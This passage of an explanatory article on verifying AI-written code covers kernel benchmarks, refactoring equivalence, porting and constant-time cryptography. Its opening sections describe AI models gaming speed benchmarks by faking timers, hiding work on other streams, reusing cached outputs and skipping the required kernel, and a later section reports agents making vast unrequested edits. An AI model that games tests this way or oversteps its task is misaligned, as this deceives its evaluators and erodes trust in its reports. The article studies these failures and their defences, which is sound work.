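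Whether lower precision is a fault depends on the specification. Lin and colleagues permit it in some problems if the result meets a tight tolerance. When Zhang and colleagues timed the PyTorch reference, they switched on a faster, less precise mode for matrix multiplication, because PyTorch users can do the same by changing one setting. GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times, mostly because the reference was now faster.

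Most of the other rejected submissions in SOL-ExecBench produced acceptable outputs but falsified their running time. In 134 cases, the code replaced the timing functions with its own. In 100 cases, it moved work to a different stream (a queue of instructions, several of which a GPU can process at once), while the timer measured only the main stream. Another 67 submissions saved the output from the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs.

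Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered the stream trick in *CUDA-L1*, when they trained a model with speed as the reward. In an early version, 82 of its 250 kernels used the trick to hide work, for an apparent overall speedup of 18x. After the researchers made the timer wait for every stream and closed other loopholes, the average speedup was 3.12x. People on GitHub found another trick, where the kernel returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the harness compared the outputs, after the timer had stopped.

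A proof of equivalence would not catch a false timing, because running time is not part of the input-output function. One defence is to calculate the shortest time the hardware would need. The ReLU problem has to read 1.6 billion four-byte numbers and write as many back, about 12.9 gigabytes in total. The GPU that Zhang and colleagues used can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so no kernel that does all this reading and writing could finish in less than about 2.7 milliseconds. SOL-ExecBench computes a minimum time for every problem and treats any faster result as a reason to investigate.

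### Breaking the rules without breaking the function

When Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5 to write kernels, they found six kinds of cheating. The model

- called PyTorch's existing routine instead of writing a kernel;
- called the existing routine and then used its own kernel only to copy the result;
- wrote kernels that added 0 or multiplied by 1;
- ran a kernel and ignored its output;
- put its kernel in a branch that never ran;
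- defined a kernel and never called it.

None of these necessarily changes the function or makes the measured time wrong. A program that calls PyTorch's own routine is correct, and an equivalence checker would accept it. The model broke a rule about the implementation, which was that it must write a kernel. Someone who only wanted a correct program could safely use most of these results. They are a problem for training because a model rewarded for them doesn't learn to write kernels.

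Tehrani and colleagues responded with static review, which examines the code without running it. A program follows every name from the entry point and gives a reward of 0 if it never reaches a kernel. This catches kernels that the code defines but never mentions again. It misses kernels named only in a branch that never runs, so a second copy of GPT-5 then looks for the remaining tricks. With these defences in place, training raised the model's first-attempt success rate on 264 problems from 43.7 to 77.0 percent. Success still meant that the outputs matched on sampled inputs to within 0.001.

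The different faults need different remedies:

| What the code did | Correct outputs? | Honest timing? | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned ReLU's input unchanged | Only for inputs of 0 or more | Yes | Negative test inputs |
| Used 16 bits instead of 32 | Only roughly | Yes | Tighter tolerance |
| Hid work on another stream | Yes | No | A clock that waits for all streams, or a ban on extra ones |
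| Replaced the timing function | Yes | No | Checking that function's memory address before and after the run |
| Saved and reused an output | Only if the input repeats | No | Fresh inputs at new memory addresses |
| Called PyTorch's own routine | Yes | Yes | Static review |

### How well does review by another model work?

Zhang and colleagues asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to examine the 453 kernels that had passed the varied inputs and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six. After reading these, the researchers cleared two that were only tuned to the stated sizes and classed the other four as cheating, including the one that mixed up rows and columns. They then removed the test inputs from the prompts for those four problems, and the new kernels did not have these faults.

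The figure of four in 453 includes only kernels that both judges rejected. Claude alone objected to eight more, which the study describes as incorrect simplifications whose results happened to fall within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone objected to another 34, mostly over NaN and other rare inputs.

The judges can also be wrong about why a kernel fails. One of the four kernels computes running products: the first number, the first two multiplied together, the first three, and so on. Products of random numbers below 1 soon become too small for the format and round to 0. The kernel stops at that point and leaves the remaining outputs at 0. It stops only when the product is exactly 0, and 0 times any finite number is 0, so Claude was wrong to write that this would give wrong results for inputs of 1 or more. GPT-5.5 correctly objected that a later NaN or infinity should change the result. For finite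 inputs, the shortcut looks to me like a legitimate optimization.

Another countermeasure is to test the kernel in the software that will use it, because the running time of a complete system is harder to fake. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took 31 tasks from real AI frameworks, put each new kernel into its framework, and measured the speed and accuracy of whole AI models. The models that wrote the kernels succeeded on 18.71 percent of the tasks on average. The AI models that ran the kernels kept their accuracy in only 47.65 percent of cases, and their end-to-end speed hardly changed. However, a model's overall accuracy is a coarse measure, so this kind of test could miss a kernel that is wrong only on rare inputs.

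### Stricter tests for encryption code

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes tests for code that computes on encrypted data, where there is less room for approximation. For one of the two encryption schemes, the tests encrypted random inputs, ran the new code on them, decrypted the results and compared them with the expected answers. For the other, the tests used a hidden set of encrypted inputs and outputs. A separate check rejected any change to the encryption settings that would put security below the usual standard of 128 bits.

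The first version of the tests missed some cases of one operation, which looks up its answer in a table using three input bits. The researchers changed the evaluator to try all eight combinations of those bits, so for that lookup the test is as good as a proof.

Within 24 hours, the search made the main operation of the first scheme 2.5 times as fast. The largest gain came from removing a conversion between number formats. The data consisted of whole numbers from 0 to 255, all of which the 16-bit format already in use stores exactly, though it would round 257 to 256. Like GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, the change is therefore safe only because of the range of the inputs. Here an earlier step of the encryption method guarantees that range, while the inputs to ReLU were positive only because the test happened to draw them that way. Tests on sampled inputs can't distinguish these two cases, so someone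 has to know which inputs the specification allows.

### What a passed test supports

If a test covers every allowed input and demands the exact output, passing it proves equivalence. Otherwise it supports a statement about probability. Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs that the harness might draw. As Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues explain in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, the chance that it passes k independent tests is

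(1 − ε)^k.

If a program is wrong on one input in 10,000, it passes 1,000 random tests about 90 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 30,000 tests. If a program passes 1,000 random tests, we can be about 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3 percent of inputs drawn the same way. That is good evidence for many purposes, and it takes little effort to get.

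Passing is evidence only about the kinds of inputs the test can draw. The original KernelBench test had zero chance of drawing the negative numbers on which the ReLU shortcut fails. With ε = 0, (1 − ε)^k is 1 however large k is, so the shortcut was certain to pass.

The calculation also assumes that nobody selected the program because it passed the tests. An optimizer may try thousands of candidates and keep the fastest one that passes. A candidate that skips part of the work is often faster than a correct one, so if even a few faulty candidates pass, the one selected is disproportionately likely to be faulty. Passing the same test is therefore weaker evidence for a program selected by a search than for one that someone wrote without seeing the test. Tests that the search did not use avoid this problem, as long as nobody feeds their results back into it.

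### Benchmarks that demand proofs

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require a proof along with the code. They formalized six real bugs from Python libraries that the libraries' own tests had missed. One function was supposed to list the rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original place. It compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original, so when given the list 1, 0, it accepted 1, 0 as a valid rearrangement. A one-line specification exposes the bug. The researchers deliberately left that specification incomplete, so a function that rejected every rearrangement would satisfy it.

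Proofs were still hard to get in their main experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote 189 small programs in Lean and had up to 50 attempts to prove each one correct. Claude proved 29 and GPT-5.1 proved 35. Another 113 of Claude's programs and 101 of GPT-5.1's passed their tests, but the models found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of these unproven programs are probably correct. Both models are now out of date, and Trivet's success on 147 of 148 compiler cases suggests that newer systems would do much better.

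*LARK* shows that proofs are now practical for GPU kernels on a modest scale. With different models writing the proofs, it verified 10 of 12 single-operation kernels and all five that combined several operations. It also verified nine of ten kernels from widely used AI software. The tenth had a data race, in which one thread may overwrite a value before another has read it. Tests easily miss such faults because the threads may happen to run in a safe order on the test machine.

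However, *LARK* treats floating-point numbers as exact and leaves rounding to tests. In exact arithmetic, the quick variance formula is correct and a 16-bit sum equals a 32-bit one, so this kind of proof could accept both the unstable variance kernel and the most common fault in SOL-ExecBench. A test with larger inputs or a tighter tolerance could reject them. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) instead reasons about floating-point values directly, under stated assumptions. It found faults in AI-written kernels that had passed both ordinary tests and checks based on exact numbers. Until such proofs cover more kernels, a careful developer would prove what the kernel computes in exact arithmetic and use tests to measure the rounding error.

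## Does AI refactoring preserve behaviour?

The reference program for a GPU kernel is usually short, but in refactoring it may be a large program that nobody fully understands. The aim is to restructure that program so that people can understand and change it more easily. *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) requires that this happen "without changing its observable behavior". Programmers often use "refactoring" for any tidying of code, but Fowler calls the wider activity restructuring.

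### Preconditions and fixed transformations

Opdyke (1992), in *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks*, worked out how a tool could refactor a program without changing its behaviour. Each refactoring in the thesis consists of a fixed transformation and a list of preconditions that the program must meet beforehand. If the program meets them, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs before and after the change. The designer still chooses which refactoring to apply, because a tool can check whether a change is safe but not whether it improves the design.

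Renaming is a simple example. Suppose a payroll program has a class Employee with a method bonus that returns 100. Its subclass Manager inherits bonus and also has its own method, extra, which returns 500. A programmer asks the tool to rename extra to bonus. The transformation only has to replace the name in the method's definition and in every call to it. But Manager's renamed method would then take precedence over the inherited one. Existing code that calls bonus on a Manager object would get 500 instead of 100, and the program would still compile. The tool therefore first checks whether the class already inherits a method with the new name, and stops if it does.

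Refactoring tools sometimes omit a precondition. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) describe a fault in Eclipse, a popular Java programming environment. Suppose class A has a method k that returns 10, and its subclass B replaces k with a version that returns 20. B also has a method m that calls super.k(), which runs the k belonging to the parent of the class that contains m, so m gets 10. Eclipse lets the user move m down into C, a subclass of B, without changing m's code. Because C's parent is B, super.k() now runs B's version of k, and m gets 20.

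In another case, the tool IntelliJ moved part of a method into a new method. The old code read the first element of a list only if a condition was true. The new code passed that element to the new method as an argument, and Java computes arguments before it makes the call. When the list was empty, the old program printed "ok" and the new one crashed. Even experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand the problem from the first bug report.

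Gheyi and colleagues assembled 226 such faults, reported by users of three Java tools between 2005 and 2024. In 185 of them the new code did not compile, so a programmer would have noticed at once. The other 41 silently changed the program's behaviour. A complete list of preconditions is hard to write because language features interact in many ways. Opdyke also showed that for a few refactorings no algorithm can decide in every case whether the preconditions hold. A conservative tool therefore refuses any refactoring it cannot show to be safe, much as a sound equivalence checker rejects changes it cannot prove equivalent.

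### When the old code is the only specification

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found no support in conventional tools for 61 of 100 known types of refactoring. A language model can rewrite code in any way, but it has no list of preconditions to check. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that when users repeatedly asked agents to refactor, most of the edits did not match any named refactoring. The agents also added more code than they removed, and sometimes undid their own earlier work.

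Somebody therefore has to compare the old program with the new one. The old program is often the only full record of what the code is supposed to do, which makes it a very strict specification. Suppose a function removes duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining items in their original order, so that 3, 1, 3 becomes 3, 1. A model might shorten it by converting the list to a set and back. In Python, a set of small whole numbers usually comes out in ascending order, so the new version returns 1, 3. A test on the list 1, 2, 2, 3 would pass with either version. Whether the new version is wrong depends on whether anyone needs the original order, which can't be determined from the old code.

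*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) lists four things to settle before such a comparison: which inputs are allowed, which behaviour callers can observe, what to assume about outside systems, and how to treat runs that do not finish in time. Few projects have written these down.

### How often models change behaviour

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how often six models broke short Python programs when refactoring them. They took 364 programs from three standard collections and asked each model to make every program faster and, separately, simpler, which produced 4,368 refactorings. They told the models to return unchanged any program they could not change safely.

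The researchers then used differential fuzzing, which runs two versions of a program on the same generated inputs and compares the outputs. GPT-4 had drafted rules for each program's inputs, such as their types and how they relate to each other, and people had checked these rules. A fuzzer generated 2,000 inputs for each single function and 1,000 for each longer program. The researchers counted a refactoring as non-equivalent if they found even one mismatch.

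Dristi and Dwyer found that 933 of 3,538 refactorings, or 26 percent, changed the program's behaviour. The 3,538 exclude refactorings that failed to compile or ran out of time.

| Model | Refactorings that changed behaviour |
|---|---|
| Codestral | 35.1% |
| StarChat2 | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 22.0% |
| Olmo-3 | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |

Simplifying a program was about as risky as speeding it up. The share of faulty refactorings was highest, at 32 percent, in the collection with the longest programs. Fuzzing tries only a sample of inputs, so some of the remaining refactorings may also be faulty.

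The programs' own tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty refactorings, or just over a fifth. More tests did not obviously help. The collection with 21 tests per program missed a slightly larger share than the one with eight, perhaps because many of its tests exercise the same paths through the code.

*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns against reading that 21 percent as a failure rate for all refactorings. The 202 cases are just under 6 percent of the refactorings that Dristi and Dwyer analysed. If all the equivalent refactorings passed the tests, a developer who kept only those that passed would be keeping 2,807, of which 202, or about 7 percent, are wrong.

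Most of these models are long out of date. GPT-4o, the best of them, came out in 2024. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 60 tasks that ranged from an 18-line routine to a repository of 48,000 lines. The agents had to make the code faster, which is not quite what Fowler means by refactoring, but both require that callers see no difference. Hidden tests compared return values, error messages and other outputs with those of the original, and any mismatch counted as a failure.

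When the agents edited code in its original language, 86.5 percent of the attempts passed. The failures presumably include both code that did not build and code that silently behaved differently. Some attempts failed narrowly. One agent rewrote a Python package for network addresses and passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks, but broke some obscure rules about subnet masks. The result is hard to compare with Dristi and Dwyer's, because many of the tasks were much larger and the tests were fixed in advance. Still, roughly one attempt in seven failed, so the output of current models also needs checking.

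On large refactorings, the most common problem seems to be unfinished work. Shi and colleagues collected 170 real refactorings from open-source projects. These changed 11.5 files on average, and one changed 244 files of NASA's flight software. The best model completed 41.2 percent of them. Failed attempts typically changed fewer files than the human solution. If an agent renames a function but misses two of the files that call it, the program may not build, which is easy to notice.

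A second model might catch faults that tests miss. Gheyi and colleagues showed models the code before and after each of the 226 faulty refactorings from conventional tools. GPT-5.4 got 93.8 percent right, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, got 80.5 percent. The programs were at most 28 lines long, so the scores suggest only that models can spot many known kinds of mistake in small examples. Because every refactoring was faulty, the test did not measure how often the models reject a correct change.

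### Refactorings mixed into other changes

So far, the task was only to refactor, but in practice agents often refactor code while adding a feature or fixing a bug. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Refactoring*, examined 14,998 commits by coding agents in open-source Java projects (a commit is a recorded set of changes with a message describing it) and found 51,412 refactorings. By their count, 26.1 percent of the commits explicitly targeted refactoring. Of the refactorings, 18,801, or 36.6 percent, were in commits whose messages gave no sign of refactoring.

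The true share of unannounced refactoring is probably higher, because the study counted a commit as explicit refactoring if it contained a refactoring and its message matched any of 87 patterns, including words beginning with "add" and "fix". A commit called "Add login page" that also renamed a variable would count as explicit. Nearly 90 percent of the commits came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, so the results may not apply to other agents.

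Horikawa and colleagues studied how the changes affected code quality, but did not test whether behaviour stayed the same. Their detection tool recognizes a refactoring by the structure of the code change, so it can include changes that alter behaviour. For example, the second most common operation in the explicit commits was changing a variable's type. If a Java variable of type int holds 2,147,483,647 and the program adds 1, the value wraps around to a large negative number. With type long, it becomes 2,147,483,648. Such a type change may well be an improvement, but it isn't always a refactoring in Fowler's sense.

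Changes in behaviour are hard to see when a refactoring is mixed with a fix. Suppose a shop delivers free for orders over 50 euros, and a customer complains that an order of exactly 50 should qualify. The fix is to replace `>` with `>=`, but the agent also splits the function into three, renames its variables, and accidentally changes how the total is rounded. The reviewer then has to find the two lines that change a result among 200 altered lines that all look like tidying.

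Automatic checks don't help much here either. An equivalence checker should find a difference, because the fix is meant to change behaviour. If it stops at the first one, it may report only an order of exactly 50 euros, where the reviewer expects a difference, and miss the one caused by rounding.

The usual advice is to commit the refactoring and the fix separately. Any difference in behaviour in the refactoring commit is then a mistake, and a machine can look for it. The fix is one line that a person can read.

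Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring Runaway*, found that people added unrequested refactorings more often than agents did. They compared 3,691 patches by agents with human solutions to the same 128 Java issues, none of which asked for refactoring. Of the agents' patches, 21.43 percent contained refactorings, with an average of 0.66 per patch, compared with 36.72 percent of the human patches, with an average of 1.75.

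But agents occasionally go much further. In one case that Tian and colleagues found on GitHub, someone asked an agent to remove three lines of unused code, and it produced 16,881 lines of changes in 89 files, too many for anyone to review properly. In another, an agent only had to lengthen a timeout in a test, but it added so much defensive code that the developers told it to keep its changes to a minimum.

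The agents' patches that included refactorings had 58 percent lower odds of compiling than those that didn't, after controlling for issue difficulty, patch size and other factors. They were not significantly more or less likely to resolve the issue. This is only a correlation, and the models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, are old.

Tian and colleagues recommend single-purpose commits but did not test whether they help reviewers catch more mistakes. They did test a tool that uses a model to remove unnecessary refactorings from a patch and repair unsafe ones. Among patches that had not resolved their issue, the tool raised the share that compiled from 19 to 38 percent on average, and about 3 percent then passed all the tests. Leaving out needless refactoring evidently avoids some errors, which is a different benefit from making errors easier to see.

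Separation also works only if the refactoring commit contains nothing else. An agent's label is weak evidence of that, because commit messages are a poor guide to what commits contain. Somebody has to check the refactoring commit, and Dristi and Dwyer's results suggest that the project's existing tests will miss some changes in behaviour. Reviewers may not catch them either. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers had accepted 129 sets of refactoring changes that introduced new code quality warnings, and 27 that introduced new security warnings. Many such warnings are harmless, so accepting some of these changes may have been sensible.

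### Behaviour that nobody promised

Even a perfect comparison cannot determine which differences matter. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its documentation promises.

Many sorting libraries, for example, sort short lists with insertion sort, which normally keeps ties in their original order, although the C++ standard does not guarantee this. A programmer who sorts the help desk's three tickets will see Bob, Ann, Cy every time, and may write a test that expects that order. If the library then switches to another algorithm, Cy may come before Ann. The test would fail even though the new routine still meets the standard. A program that compares today's sorted list with yesterday's would also report changes that never happened. Google's engineers spent around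 a year clearing up this kind of dependence before they could replace their sorting routine.

An agent that has only the old code cannot tell which parts of its behaviour are intended and which are accidental. If it preserves everything, it may have to keep the structure it was supposed to improve, but if it guesses what to keep, it may break a program that uses the code without the developers' knowledge.

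The Code Whisperer's *What Is Refactoring* discusses the objection that almost any change to code risks altering something observable, which would make refactoring impossible. People can resolve this by deciding which behaviour must be preserved, as Wang and colleagues did for every task in their benchmark. For a whole repository, the agent had to preserve the commands, the output and the files that the program writes, and could redesign everything else. Developers can also stop people from relying on accidental behaviour. If a library shuffles its input before each sort during testing, as Google's did, a program that depends on the order of equal items fails early, while its author can still fix it easily.

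### Porting to another language

Porting a program to a new language replaces every line, so only its behaviour stays fixed. The agents in *FrontierRefactor* did much worse at this than at editing code in place. When they rewrote whole packages, typically around 1,400 lines long, only 32.6 percent of attempts passed the behavioural tests.

In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) set agents to move 20 complete projects to a new language, framework, platform or build system. An agent could pass the tests by handing back the old program, so a run also had to complete the migration. Of the 520 runs, 30 passed every test without completing the migration, and 88 passed every test and completed it. Six other agents then had an hour each to find something that the old version did and the new one didn't, and had to prove it with a test that ran. They succeeded against 60 of the 88,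 so 28 runs passed every stage. Only 4 of the 182 runs that involved a change of language did so.

Some of the differences they found were plainly faults. Others raise the question of whether an old program's quirks are part of its specification. A Go library for reading configuration files reads "21:59:43,10" as a time with a fraction of a second, but only because Go's own date routine accepts a comma in place of the decimal point. A Zig version treated the value as ordinary text, and the benchmark counted this as an error. By Hyrum's law, somebody's files may well contain such a comma.

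The same question arises when the old behaviour is a bug. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes a C-to-Rust port of the Linux code that reads a USB camera's description of its video formats. The team used language models at every step. An earlier version of the C code could write outside its memory, and attackers used this to unlock phones. After the team corrected one mistake in the port, differential fuzzing found no differences in 54,019 runs.

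Both versions were wrong, however. They computed the size of a video frame in bytes as

bits per pixel × width × height / 8,

using 32-bit arithmetic. For 32 bits per pixel, a width of 16,384 and a height of 8,192, the product is exactly 2^32, which wraps around to 0. The code therefore records a size of 0 for a frame that needs 512 megabytes. In ordinary C this overflow would be undefined behaviour, but the kernel's developers compile with an option that defines it as wrapping around, so an equivalent port has to return 0 as well.

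The Rust port did not have to reproduce the C version's behaviour for the memory fault that attackers had exploited. The behaviour of a C program that writes outside its memory is undefined, so stopping with an error is a valid refinement. When the team put the fault back into both versions as an experiment, the C version overwrote memory and the Rust version stopped safely.

Klaus's team reported the wrong frame size to the kernel's maintainers. Somebody else had reported it ten days earlier, and the maintainers asked the team to help complete the fix in the C code. It is generally sensible for a port to reproduce old bugs first, because a machine can then compare the two versions without a list of exceptions, and people can decide about each bug separately. An agent that quietly corrects a bug during the port may help users, but it also makes a decision about the specification that no reviewer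 has seen.

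## What can change while the specified function stays the same?

A proof of equivalence does not cover running time, memory use or power consumption, and people usually want an AI to change at least one of these. But in code that handles secrets, these properties can matter as much as the outputs.

### Two equivalent ways to choose a value

Suppose a function must return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if the bit is 0. The obvious version branches: if the bit is 1, return x, otherwise return y. Another version uses only arithmetic. It computes a mask, −bit, which is all 0s if the bit is 0. If the bit is 1, the mask is all 1s, because unsigned numbers wrap around. The function then returns

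(x & mask) | (y & ~mask),

where & is bitwise "and", | is bitwise "or", and ~ flips every bit. If x is 1100, y is 1010 and the secret bit is 1, this gives 1100 | 0000, which is x. If the secret bit is 0, it gives 0000 | 1010, which is y.

The two versions return the same result for every input, and neither relies on undefined behaviour, so an equivalence checker would accept either as a replacement for the other. But the branching version runs different instructions depending on the secret bit. Its two paths may take different amounts of time, and they can leave the processor's cache and branch predictor (the circuit that predicts which way the next branch will go) in different states. Another program on the same machine can sometimes measure these side channels, which are physical effects that reveal secret data.

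Leaking one bit at a time can reveal a whole key. In its simplest form, decryption with RSA, a common encryption method, works through the secret key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication wherever the bit is 1. To hide the bits, a careful library does the multiplication every time and uses the masked select to keep or discard the result. If the select branches instead, an attacker who can see which branch is taken each time can recover the key.

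The main rules of constant-time programming are that no branch and no memory address may depend on a secret. Despite the name, the running time may still vary with public inputs, such as the length of a message.

### How often compilers undo the protection

A compiler can turn the masked version into the branching one. The LLVM component that simplifies arithmetic may replace the mask pattern with a single "select" instruction in LLVM's internal code. A later component, specific to each type of processor, decides how to carry out the select. On ordinary PC processors it often uses a conditional move, which doesn't branch, but on RISC-V and MIPS processors it may use a branch. Alive2 would not report an error, because the result is the same.

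In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in practice. They compiled eight widely used cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures, using more than 20 versions of GCC and LLVM at up to seven levels of optimization. They then tested up to 11 algorithms in each compiled library, for a total of 44,604 experiments. Of these, 37,818 finished. The others failed because the code did not compile or the machine ran out of memory.

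In each experiment, a tool ran the compiled program in an emulator with different secret keys and kept all other inputs and random numbers fixed. It recorded every branch and memory address, so any difference between the recordings must come from the key. The researchers also filtered out the leaks they could identify as already present in the source code.

The tool found at least one branch that depended on a secret in 429 of 5,716 compiled libraries (7.5 percent), and at least one memory access that did in 368 (6.4 percent). It flagged 13,341 issues in total, in five of the eight libraries. That total is inflated because the tool counted the same code again wherever it reappeared. In the Botan library, for example, the same few issues came up more than 100 times in every experiment with one algorithm on MIPS.

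| Library | Flagged issues, with repeats |
|---|---|
| HACL* | 7,109 |
| Botan | 5,499 |
| BearSSL | 507 |
| BoringSSL | 224 |
| Libsodium | 2 |
| OpenSSL, WolfSSL, MbedTLS | 0 |

HACL*'s developers had formally verified that its source code was free of such leaks. But some versions of LLVM compiled one of its functions, a masked select like the one above, into branches for RISC-V and 32-bit PC processors. For MIPS and one family of ARM processors, they produced code that used the secret to compute the address of the value to load, which an attacker may be able to detect through the cache. The proof about the source code was still correct, but it didn't apply to the compiled program. HACL*'s developers advise people to use a verified compiler, though many use an ordinary one.

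Some of the changes did not make the code faster. One Botan function combines a number with a carry by exclusive-or. LLVM 15 compiled it for RISC-V so that the program skips the operation if the carry is 0, although testing the carry takes longer than the exclusive-or. Turning off optimizations reduced the number of leaks but did not remove them all.

Schneider and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of the leaks, and some may reveal only a single bit or nothing useful. But their method can also miss leaks, because it compared only eight recordings per experiment. *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (2025) also found that source code that looks safe only sometimes produces a safe program. But it found evidence supporting the claims made for BearSSL and libsodium, so the verdict on a library probably depends on which compilers and settings one tries.

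Programmers cannot solve the problem by learning which patterns are safe. No compiler in the study introduced a leak into a masked select in another widely copied piece of code, but when Schneider and colleagues made harmless-looking changes to such code, for example by moving the select into its own function, leaks appeared. LLVM began to simplify masks aggressively in version 12, and the number of leaks rose from that version on. *Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025) traces leaks to the individual optimizations that cause them, so that developers can switch those off without modifying the compiler.

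### Why refinement does not protect secrets

Timing is only one way in which a secret can escape from a correct program. Suppose a specification says that a program must print 0 or 1, and the program has access to a secret bit. Here are three programs that meet the specification, with each possible run written as (secret, output):

| Program | Possible runs | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 |
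|---|---|---|---|
| Prints 0 or 1 at random | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Always prints 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Prints the secret | (0,0), (1,1) | 0 | 1 |

Any single run of the program that prints the secret could also have come from the random program. If the output is 1 when the secret is 1, an observer who sees only that run can't tell which program produced it. Detecting the leak requires comparing runs with different secrets.

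Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use nearly the same example to introduce a general theory. They call the record of one run a trace, and describe a system by the set T of all traces it can produce. A trace property is a set P of permitted traces. The system satisfies it if every one of its traces is permitted:

T ⊆ P.

"The program prints 0 or 1" is a trace property, and so is "the program never writes to the network after reading a file". A hyperproperty is a set H of permitted systems, so it is a set of sets of traces. The system satisfies it if

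T ∈ H.

This lets a rule compare runs. For example, "the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is" is a hyperproperty. In the table, the random program and the one that always prints 0 both satisfy it.

No trace property can express that rule. If some trace property P did, all four runs of the random program would have to be in P, because that program doesn't leak the secret. But both runs of the leaking program are among those four, so the leaking program would satisfy P too.

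In this setting, one system refines another if its traces are a subset of the other's. Refinement therefore preserves every trace property, because if S ⊆ P and T ⊆ S, then T ⊆ P. It preserves a hyperproperty only if the hyperproperty is closed under subsets, meaning that removing traces from a permitted system always leaves a permitted system. The secrecy rule above is not closed under subsets, because removing two runs from the random program gives the program that prints the secret.

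Refinement can also break a rule about average speed. Suppose the average response time over all runs must be at most one second, and a system answers in either 0.5 or 1.4 seconds, for an average of 0.95. A refinement may keep only the slow runs, which raises the average to 1.4. Refinement preserves a limit on the longest response time because that limit applies to each run separately.

Some secrecy rules do survive refinement. Clarkson and Schneider prove this for every safety hyperproperty, which is a rule whose violation can always be shown with a finite number of partial runs. Under one such rule, two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start must keep looking the same. A violation consists of two runs, and removing runs from a system can't create a new pair. But the rule is so strict that the random program breaks it, since an outsider can see it print 0 in one run and 1 in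 another. Before giving the specification to an optimizer, a designer who wants this protection therefore has to settle every choice an outsider could observe.

Mantel (2001) already called it well known that refinement does not in general preserve rules about the flow of information, and proposed restricted kinds of refinement that do. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, makes the same point about the notion of refinement used to define compiler correctness.

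The masked select fails for a different reason. Ordinary compiler correctness uses traces that record only inputs and outputs, so a branch on the secret does not appear in them. Constant time is a rule of the safe kind, since two runs are enough to refute it. If the traces recorded every branch, no refinement of the masked version could introduce a branch on the secret.

Any choice that a specification leaves open can carry a message. The help desk's specification allowed tickets with the same priority in any order. A routine could put Ann ahead of Cy when a secret bit is 1 and behind when it is 0, and every list would still be correctly sorted. Twenty tied tickets have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, enough to encode 61 bits of a password. The last digits of a number can also carry a message if a test allows for rounding. Requiring exact equivalence to an existing deterministic program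 closes these two channels, but not the ones that involve timing.

### Erased keys and missed deadlines

Programs that handle a secret key often overwrite it with zeros after use, in case an attacker later reads the memory. Compilers routinely remove an assignment if nothing reads the variable afterwards, because the assignment cannot affect the output. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (Namjoshi and Tabajara, 2019) explains that this optimization, though correct, deletes the line that erases the key. Compilers offer directives to prevent this, but they are not portable and may not stop other leaks.

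Namjoshi and Tabajara require every leak in the optimized program to match a leak of the same kind in the original. Requiring only that a secure program stay secure would be too weak, because that rule doesn't restrict what the compiler does to a program that already leaks something. For example, if a program stops early when its key is invalid, an observer learns whether the key is valid. The original program is therefore not secure, so the optimized one could expose the whole key and the compiler would still satisfy the weaker rule.

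A change that improves average speed can also make important cases slower. Suppose an AI replaces insertion sort with a simple quicksort that splits each list around its first element. The number of comparisons falls from about 2.5 billion to about 2.3 million on a random list of 100,000 numbers, but rises from 99,999 to about 5 billion on a list of the same length that is already in order. The outputs are identical, and a benchmark that uses random lists would show only the gain. The slowdown could make a controller miss a deadline, and an attacker who can choose the inputs could use it to bring a server to a halt.

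Researchers have proved limits on running time for some systems. Barthe describes a verified analysis of worst-case running time built on CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Another project's compiler, for an 8-bit processor, comes with a proof that time and memory limits worked out from the source code also hold for the machine code.

### Power use and physical quirks

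Power use matters for batteries and cooling, but it is also a side channel. A digital circuit uses energy when its bits change, so someone who can probe the circuit may learn about its data from the current it draws. Optimizing for low power can make this leak worse. Clock gating, for example, makes power use depend on a secret key if the key determines which registers are idle. Chang and colleagues applied clock gating to two encryption circuits, but their acceptance rules did not cover information leakage.

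An implementation can also depend on physical effects that nobody meant it to use. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a 10-by-10 block of cells on an FPGA. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one without a clock. Thompson tested every candidate on the physical chip, kept the better ones and recombined them. After a few thousand generations, the circuit could tell the tones apart almost perfectly.

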